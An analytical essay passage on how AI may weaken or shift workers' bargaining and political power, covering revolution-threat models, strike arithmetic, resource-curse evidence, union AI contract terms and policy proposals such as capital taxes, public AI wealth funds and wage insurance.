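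Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a frightened elite could not keep its power just by handing out money, because poor people would not have trusted the payments to continue. Suppose four-fifths of a country's people earn 50 each, while the average income is 100. If the highest workable tax is 30 percent of everyone's income, sharing the revenue equally raises a poor person's income to 65. A revolution would destroy half of the economy and leave the poor with 62.5 each. They would therefore prefer the tax to a revolution, but a revolution to staying at 50.

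Revolutions are possible only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite would pay the tax at those times and stop afterward. If revolution were possible in half of all years, poor people would average 57.5, so they would do better to revolt while they could. Giving them the vote solves this, because a poor majority can then keep the tax in place every year. But if revolution were possible in more than five years out of six, their average would be more than 62.5, and the elite could keep its power by paying the tax.

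Well-organized workers may therefore get welfare instead of political power. Germany had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century, and its rulers created a welfare state while keeping control of the government. (Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020).)

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure the threat at home, and found strong support for the theory. They also found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights.

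The threat in this theory is revolution, and people do not need a job to revolt. Losing one may even make them more willing, as in the model of automation and repression described earlier. AI weakens strikes by doing the strikers' work, but to weaken the threat of revolt, it would also have to help governments watch or control crowds.

### How AI changes a strike

A simplified rule, which is not Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, covers both kinds of threat. Owners or rulers concede when

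cost of conceding < chance of a strike or revolt × damage it would do

Suppose the claims staff at an insurance company demand a raise that would cost $6 million. If the company refuses, there is a 50 percent chance of a four-week strike, which would cost it $5 million a week. The expected loss is half of $20 million, or $10 million, so the company should agree. AI that keeps some of the claims moving changes the calculation:

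| Share of claims AI can handle during a strike | Damage from the strike | Expected loss from refusing | Does the company agree to $6 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 30% | $14 million | $7 million | Yes |
| 60% | $8 million | $4 million | No |
| 90% | $2 million | $1 million | No |

The staff keep some power. At 60 percent, they could still win a raise costing $3 million. But they may become less willing to strike once they expect it to achieve little, which would further reduce the expected loss.

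Workers can lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs, because an AI system that makes too many mistakes to replace them permanently may still be good enough to replace them for four weeks.

AI can also give some workers more bargaining power. Suppose the system handles all routine claims, but the law requires one of 50 specialists to approve each payment. If those specialists strike, payments stop and the company again loses $5 million a week. A generous raise for 50 people costs much less than $6 million, so the company has a strong incentive to agree.

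### What if almost nobody were needed?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. They compare the problem to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to be governed badly. A government that lives on oil money does not need its citizens to be productive, so it has less reason to educate them or give them what they want. Governments and companies that live on AI income would be in a similar position.

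The Intelligence Curse gives two reasons why powerful organizations look after people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power through elections or revolt. AI would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, that preference will not keep schools funded if parents have no income and the government gains nothing from educated workers.

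They also suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached similar levels, governments would depend much less on people's wages.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that people influence institutions both deliberately, for example by voting or striking, and without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. A government needs people to staff its offices and army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced the officials and soldiers, the influence that comes from being needed would disappear, and voting and striking would become less effective too.

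Redistribution might not restore workers' bargaining power. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could be comfortable, but they would rely for money on a state that no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people lose influence but keep their living standards. It also describes an absolute form, in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

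Both works assume that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, much of the argument would no longer apply.

### Do people have to be useful to have power?

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. In 2005, President George W. Bush campaigned to move part of Social Security, the US public pension, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan. Pensioners are numerous and vote reliably, and their votes count as much as those of people who earn a wage.

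Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political power after they stop working, but they have allies that a mostly jobless population would lack. Younger workers pay for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. The owners of AI companies would not expect to become unemployed, so they would have less reason to support people who are. But jobless people would be a much larger group of voters than pensioners are.

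Those votes would become worthless only if a government stopped holding fair elections or found a way to ignore them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that elites cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a less visible process, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret laws. That could happen without a coup, though voters would have to put up with it for years.

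Oil-rich countries offer the best available test of whether governments neglect people they do not need. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) concludes that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Among countries that began as dictatorships, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2008. Many of those countries are in the Middle East and North Africa, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil from the region's history.

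Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the claim that relying on natural resources leads to authoritarian rule. They followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism. Some results even suggested that resources helped democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without it did so more than twice as often.

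Andersen and Ross think the difference is who received the money. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts. Only then could rulers use the money to cut taxes and reward supporters. If this is right, AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, because most of its profits go to private companies. The comparison is imperfect, since the largest AI companies are American and can influence their own government in ways a foreign oil company could not. But it suggests that if a dictatorship collected heavy taxes on AI, the danger Drago and Laine describe would increase.

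The evidence on existing democracies is much less alarming. According to Ross, some researchers find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms weaker ones. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil, and its government has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana, which found huge oil reserves much more recently, has so far not followed the pattern of the resource curse. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions protected Norway, but point out that few countries have institutions as good.

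Even dictatorships differ in how much their people benefit from resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from resources per person, and one man ruled each of them for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that Oman and most other Gulf monarchies were generous to their people because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

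This evidence suggests that AI income could help dictators stay in power. It gives much less reason to think that people in established democracies would lose their rights because they had lost their economic value.

### Who gains leverage when wages polarize?

If AI only polarizes wages, most people remain necessary. In the United States, more than half of what businesses produce still goes to workers as pay, so the government could not easily do without the taxes on that pay. More immediately, some workers would gain bargaining power and others would lose it.

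Patients at a clinic would notice within hours if the nurse or the cleaner went on strike, whereas AI could probably cover for a striking bookkeeper for a month. But the clinic's need for cleaning gives a particular cleaner little power. If AI displaces bookkeepers and some of them apply for cleaning jobs, the owner can hire one to replace the cleaner, even though no machine can do the cleaning. The nurse is safer because a bookkeeper would need years of training to take over. Polarization would therefore tend to help workers whose jobs need people and whose skills are scarce, such as nurses and electricians.

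Workers who are still needed and workers AI can replace might also find it harder to act together. If a nurse can win a raise alone, she has less reason to strike for a bookkeeper. Employers can gain bargaining power even without automation when workers have few other job offers, as already seems to have happened to many American office workers.

### What unions have won

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won the best-known early limits on AI. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. They also cannot treat AI-written text as source material, because doing so could reduce a writer's credit and pay. Writers can still use AI if the studio agrees.

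Actors went on strike the same year, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and pay for using it. In June 2026, members approved a new four-year contract with 91.42 percent of the vote, and the union reported further AI protections in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract addresses the problem in the insurance example. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so a company cannot use their digital replicas to generate new material until the strike ends. This keeps the damage from a strike high even though the technology could reduce it.

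Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts also have strong protection against automation in general. They struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a contract in early 2025 that lasts until 2030. It bans fully automated port equipment and protects jobs when employers introduce partly automated machines. A small number of dockworkers can hold up a large part of the country's trade, and shippers cannot easily send the cargo elsewhere.

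Recent agreements cover a wider range of jobs:

- **Health care.** Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers' views in its decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026).
- **Universities.** Eastern Illinois University promised not to lay off union members as a direct result of generative AI, according to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers, or AFT (2026).
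- **Bookselling.** Seven workers at a Washington bookstore won a clause that lets AI "enhance" their work but not replace it, as Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) reports.

Public sector unions in Ontario have also asked for AI protections, but employers do not always agree. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an arbitration ruling that shows their resistance.

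A ban on layoffs may protect workers less than it seems to, because employers so far appear to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners. A university can obey its agreement and still leave jobs unfilled when people retire. The phrase "direct result" is also open to dispute, because an employer can usually give another reason for a layoff, such as a smaller budget.

These union agreements cover few of the people most exposed to AI. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and about 6 percent of private-sector workers do. Programmers and financial analysts rarely belong to one.

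Contracts are also temporary, like the payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which last only as long as the threat that prompted them. The writers won their terms in 2023, when AI could not write a usable script. If AI can write one by the time a contract comes up for renewal, the studios will have less to fear from a strike.

### From using AI to developing it

Almost all of these terms govern how an employer uses AI. Kaiser's workers may influence which systems their hospitals adopt, but they do not decide what an AI company trains or when it releases a model. Developers would have more reason to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them if enough employers had to use it that way. So far, the agreements cover too few people to have much effect. The researchers who train the models have more direct leverage, as the revolt at OpenAI showed, but few other workers could stop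 an AI company from operating.

Many more people supply the information that AI companies use. The Writers Guild did not win a ban on training AI with members' scripts, though it reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information bargain together over its use.

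Individuals have little to bargain with because a model can usually do without any one person's work. Suppose 10,000 writers cover similar subjects. If one withdraws their work, an AI product loses $100 in value, but if all of them do, it loses $200 million. Bargaining separately, they could get at most $100 each, or $1 million in total. Together they could ask for up to $200 million, or $20,000 each.

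Under the proposal, writers would let an organization they trust negotiate for them. It could demand payment, reports on how a company uses their writing, and limits on what the company builds with it. A group of doctors, for example, might allow a company to train a diagnostic system on their notes but not a system that helps insurers reject claims. This would give people outside AI companies a say over AI development, which ordinary union contracts rarely do.

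The first obstacle is competition law, which often treats independent sellers who set terms together as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear that such bargaining is allowed. The sellers would also need a way to estimate what their information is worth and to stop companies from copying it from the web. A company that already has decades of published text may not need much more, so the sellers would have the most power over new information, such as current news or unpublished medical data.

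Authors have already won money by acting together. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated books. The settlement gave the authors no say over future models. The judge had also ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which limits what authors in a similar position could demand.

Some workers resist AI without a union or a contract. In a 2025 survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 31 percent of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI plans, for example by refusing to use the tools. Writer sells AI to businesses, so it benefits from presenting adoption as a problem it can solve. Refusing to use a bad tool may also be good judgment rather than resistance.

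Quiet resistance can still slow automation, because employers often need workers to explain how they do their jobs before AI can do those jobs instead. An experienced insurance claims handler who knows which garage inflates its bills can keep that to herself. She has this power only until the company finds out some other way, and if she withholds the information alone and in secret, she cannot ask for anything in return for sharing it.

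## Which policies could spread the income or the control?

Strikes and contracts protect workers only while employers need their labor, so many proposals rely on governments instead. A government could tax AI's gains and hand out the money, take shares in AI companies for the public, encourage AI that helps workers, or change who makes decisions about AI. Some popular proposals would share the income but not the control.

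### Taxing capital

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to come from capital one day, so they want a global tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes. They prefer taxing capital to taxing spending, partly because rich people could delay spending until a government lowered the tax. Redistributing capital would also keep economic power widely held, unlike a monthly payment from the state.

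They admit that the tax would discourage saving, which would slow growth more in an economy that grows by adding machines than it does today. Owners could also invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor then puts all returns into the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much as the other after eight or nine years. If robots that build robots earn 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year. A tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so nearly every government would have to cooperate.

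Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise. Inheritance taxes may reduce saving less than other capital taxes do, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer.

Albrecht replies that workers would bear part of a capital tax even if every country adopted it. Savers could spend their money instead of investing it. Workers would then have fewer machines, so they would produce and earn less.

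Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages. Capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, and savers keep investing as long as they earn 4 percent after depreciation and tax. The government then takes a quarter of owners' income after depreciation and gives it all to workers. Savers now need 5.3 percent before tax, and capital earns that much only once there is about a fifth less of it. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the long-run results are:

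| | No tax | Tax, savers do not respond | Tax, savers respond fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 444 | 444 | 353 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 54.7 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Workers' income, including the revenue | 60 | 64.4 | 59.4 |
| Owners' income after depreciation and tax | 17.8 | 13.3 | 14.1 |

If savers respond fully to the tax, wages eventually fall by more than it raises, leaving workers slightly worse off even though they receive all the revenue.

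Real savers are probably somewhere in between. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied changes in German towns' business taxes in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2018) and estimated that workers bore about half the burden. A company can escape a town's tax by moving to another town, so workers would probably bear less of a global tax, at least at first. Albrecht's objection also weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, and in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel imagine, workers would have little pay for a tax to reduce.

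### How high would the taxes need to be?

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* also shows what tax on the people who build AI would make up for the losses of workers it can replace. In this July 2026 model, AI lowers those workers' pay and raises the builders' pay. The required tax rate depends on the goal. The table works through a simple version with two groups of equal size, in which only builders make AI. An AI productivity of 1 is the level at which AI first becomes worth using.

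| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' pay before tax | Builders' pay before tax | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

Using a tax on builders to prevent losses for replaceable workers eventually gets easier, because builders' pay grows faster than replaceable workers' pay falls. But sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising. "Builders" can include anyone who supplies something scarce for making AI, so the tax could also fall on owners of computing equipment, energy or data.

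If one company monopolized AI, the government could tax its profits. The tax would not change how much AI the company produced, because the output that brings the most profit before tax also brings the most after it. But in one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, the profits do not cover replaceable workers' losses until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when it first became worth using. Until then, the government would also have to tax the builders to compensate those workers fully.

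A monopolist also slows the spread of AI by charging more for it. The pre-tax pay of replaceable workers then falls less, but there is less income to share. With redistribution in place, all workers in the model do better under competition.

In the model, people work the same amount whatever the tax rate. A real engineer facing a new 47 percent tax might work less or move abroad, so an actual government would probably need higher rates than those in the table to raise the same money.

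### Subsidies, insurance and cash

A government could spend the revenue on people who lose work. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it among the measures Anthropic proposes for when unemployment reaches about 5 percent.

The United States has tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to imports and took new ones at lower pay. The program paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would have received $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the program paid for itself. It stopped accepting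 new applicants in 2022. Wage insurance would not help young people who never get a first job, and they seem to be the group AI has hurt most so far.

Wage subsidies raise the incomes of low earners, but employers can capture part of the money by offering lower wages. In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010), Jesse Rothstein simulated the main US wage subsidy, the Earned Income Tax Credit. In his simulation, each dollar spent on the credit raised workers' after-tax incomes by 73 cents, while a dollar of cash aid available without working raised them by $1.39, because some people worked less and employers had to pay more to attract staff. Cash aid can therefore give workers some bargaining power, though employers bear part of the cost.

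The main problem with a universal basic income is its price. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of national income. In an experiment that Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked between one and two hours less per week than people who received $50 a month. The effect was modest, but people who expected payments for life might respond differently.

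Anthropic would reserve basic income and new taxes for when unemployment exceeds historic highs. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, and says governments should also track wages and labor's share of income. Without firm triggers based on those measures, the largest payments might never begin, even if owners received most of AI's gains.

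### Owning part of the companies

The largest proposal for public ownership is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would give half of their shares to a public fund. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or just over $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

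Most Americans supported such a transfer in a poll reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but the bill would still need the president's signature.

The fund also probably could not pay what its supporters promise. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Companies pay dividends on all their shares, so they would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than ten times Anthropic's latest annualized revenue.

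President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for this plan. OpenAI offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, every American would receive about $6.

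A government that owns AI shares also has a reason to protect their price, a conflict Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut AI share prices by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. AI companies may welcome this conflict. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that they may be looking for insurance against regulation.

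A public fund's share of control depends on its votes. In the earlier example of a clinic with two kinds of share, the founder had 10 shares with ten votes each, and investors had 90 with one vote each. Suppose the clinic gives a public fund 100 new shares without votes. The fund receives half of the $140,000 profit, but the founder still has 52.6 percent of the votes and can ignore the fund. If the new shares carry one vote each, the fund and the founder each have 34.5 percent, and each needs the investors' support to outvote the other.

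Sanders wants the public to have votes so that it can "say no" to harmful projects. Voting shares alone might not give it that power at Anthropic. Half of the company's Class A shares would carry about a quarter of the general shareholder vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. The fund would also need some of the power attached to the special shares held by the founders and the Trust.

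Existing public funds have shared income much more than control. Alaska's fund, which began with oil money, holds more than $89 billion and paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the yearly payments had not reduced employment, although more people worked part-time. Politicians can change the amount, so residents can't rely on it. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half to save money.

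Norway's much larger fund helps finance the government rather than paying citizens directly. It can hold at most 10 percent of a company's voting shares. In November 2025, it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind such funds. One difference is risk. Norway reduces its dependence on oil by investing its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, whereas a fund that could never sell its AI shares would make the public more dependent on AI.

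Universal capital accounts would give people investments. A 2025 US law already provides $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. At 6 percent a year, that $1,000 would grow to about $2,850 by age 18. The accounts can now hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to open them to more people and allow them to hold direct stakes in AI companies. Index funds already include large AI developers such as Google, so allowing direct stakes may matter less than it seems.

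Gardels, in *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom*, recommends Australia as a model. Its compulsory retirement accounts held $2.3 trillion in 2023, more than the country's yearly output. But employers pay in a percentage of each worker's wages, so people with little work accumulate little. Fund managers also usually vote the shares, which leaves savers with little control over the companies they invest in.

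### Encouraging AI that helps workers

Governments could also try to influence what companies build. Current US tax rules may push companies toward automation. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) estimated that taxes took more than 25 percent of the return on labor, but only about 5 percent of the return on software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts.

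Suppose a worker would do a job for $100,000 and an AI system would do it for $104,000. The employer also owes 7.65 percent payroll tax on the worker's wages, which raises the cost of hiring the worker to $107,650. The employer therefore chooses the AI, even though it uses more resources to do the same job.

Anthropic suggests tax incentives for companies that retain and retrain their staff. These could slow layoffs, but some of the money would go to employers who had no plans to dismiss anyone. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposed public funding for research on tools that complement workers. OpenAI's ideas include helping workers use AI to start businesses. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* dismissed that idea as a product pitch because the proposal gave government no stated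 role.

Good evidence shows that incentives can change what companies invent. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that carmakers facing higher fuel prices developed more clean technology. Similar incentives would be harder to design for AI because governments can measure a car's emissions, but nobody can reliably tell in advance whether an AI system will help workers or replace them. An assistant that makes customer service agents faster may lead their employer to hire fewer of them. A tool that lets nurses read scans would help nurses but replace radiologists.

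A tax break for AI that complements workers would encourage companies to describe their products as complementary. Taxing labor and machines more equally seems safer, since officials would not have to classify products. But it would also make machines that help workers more expensive, so it is a rather blunt way to steer technology.

### Giving more people a say

German workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). A 1994 reform dropped the rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones, so the researchers could compare companies founded just before and after the reform. Worker seats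 had no effect on pay or labor's share of income. They did not reduce investment and may have increased it.

Giving workers half of the board seats seems to affect layoffs more than pay. In *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018), E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that skilled workers at such companies were better protected from layoffs when their industry did badly. In return, they earned about 3.3 percent less. Unskilled workers did not get this protection.

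Worker seats on an AI company's board would go to people such as engineers, many of whom own valuable shares. A bookkeeper who loses work to the company's model would have no vote. Worker seats on the boards of companies that use AI would probably do more for people like her, because directors there can ask whether the savings justify the layoffs.

Competition law can make it harder for a few companies to dominate AI. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. More competition would give customers and researchers more choice, but a company would take a bigger risk if it delayed an AI model for safety reasons. In Jackson and Kanik's economic model, more competition also makes replaceable workers' pay fall further unless the government compensates them.

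Licensing would give a government the final decision on powerful models. Amodei has called existing disclosure laws insufficient and wants the government to block or reverse releases that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Large developers could afford the tests more easily than new competitors, so licensing might concentrate the industry further. It would also give power to whoever runs the licensing agency, which helps the public only if the agency answers to voters. Disclosure has less direct force, but it gives voters and journalists information they can use against companies and regulators.

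Courts currently read the US Constitution as ruling out the simplest limits on political money. In its 2010 *Citizens United* decision, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent election spending, and a lower court soon allowed unlimited donations to super PACs. Maine voters approved a $5,000 cap on such donations in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

State bans on corporate political spending seem to have affected elections. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) estimated that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision raised Republicans' chances of winning state house seats by about 4 percentage points in states that had such bans. Governments can still match small donations with public money. New York City adds $8 for each eligible dollar, which turns a $50 gift into $450. A thousand such gifts would give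 a candidate $450,000, compared with the more than $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores.

### What if wage inequality fell?

If AI lowered lawyers' pay and raised cleaners' pay, as the model of the British economy predicts, there would be less need to subsidize low wages, although people who lost their jobs could still benefit from wage insurance. Capital taxes and public ownership would matter at least as much as before, because wealth inequality rises in the same model.

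Policies on voting shares, licensing, competition and political spending would matter too, because founders' voting power and donors' wealth do not depend on pay gaps among workers.
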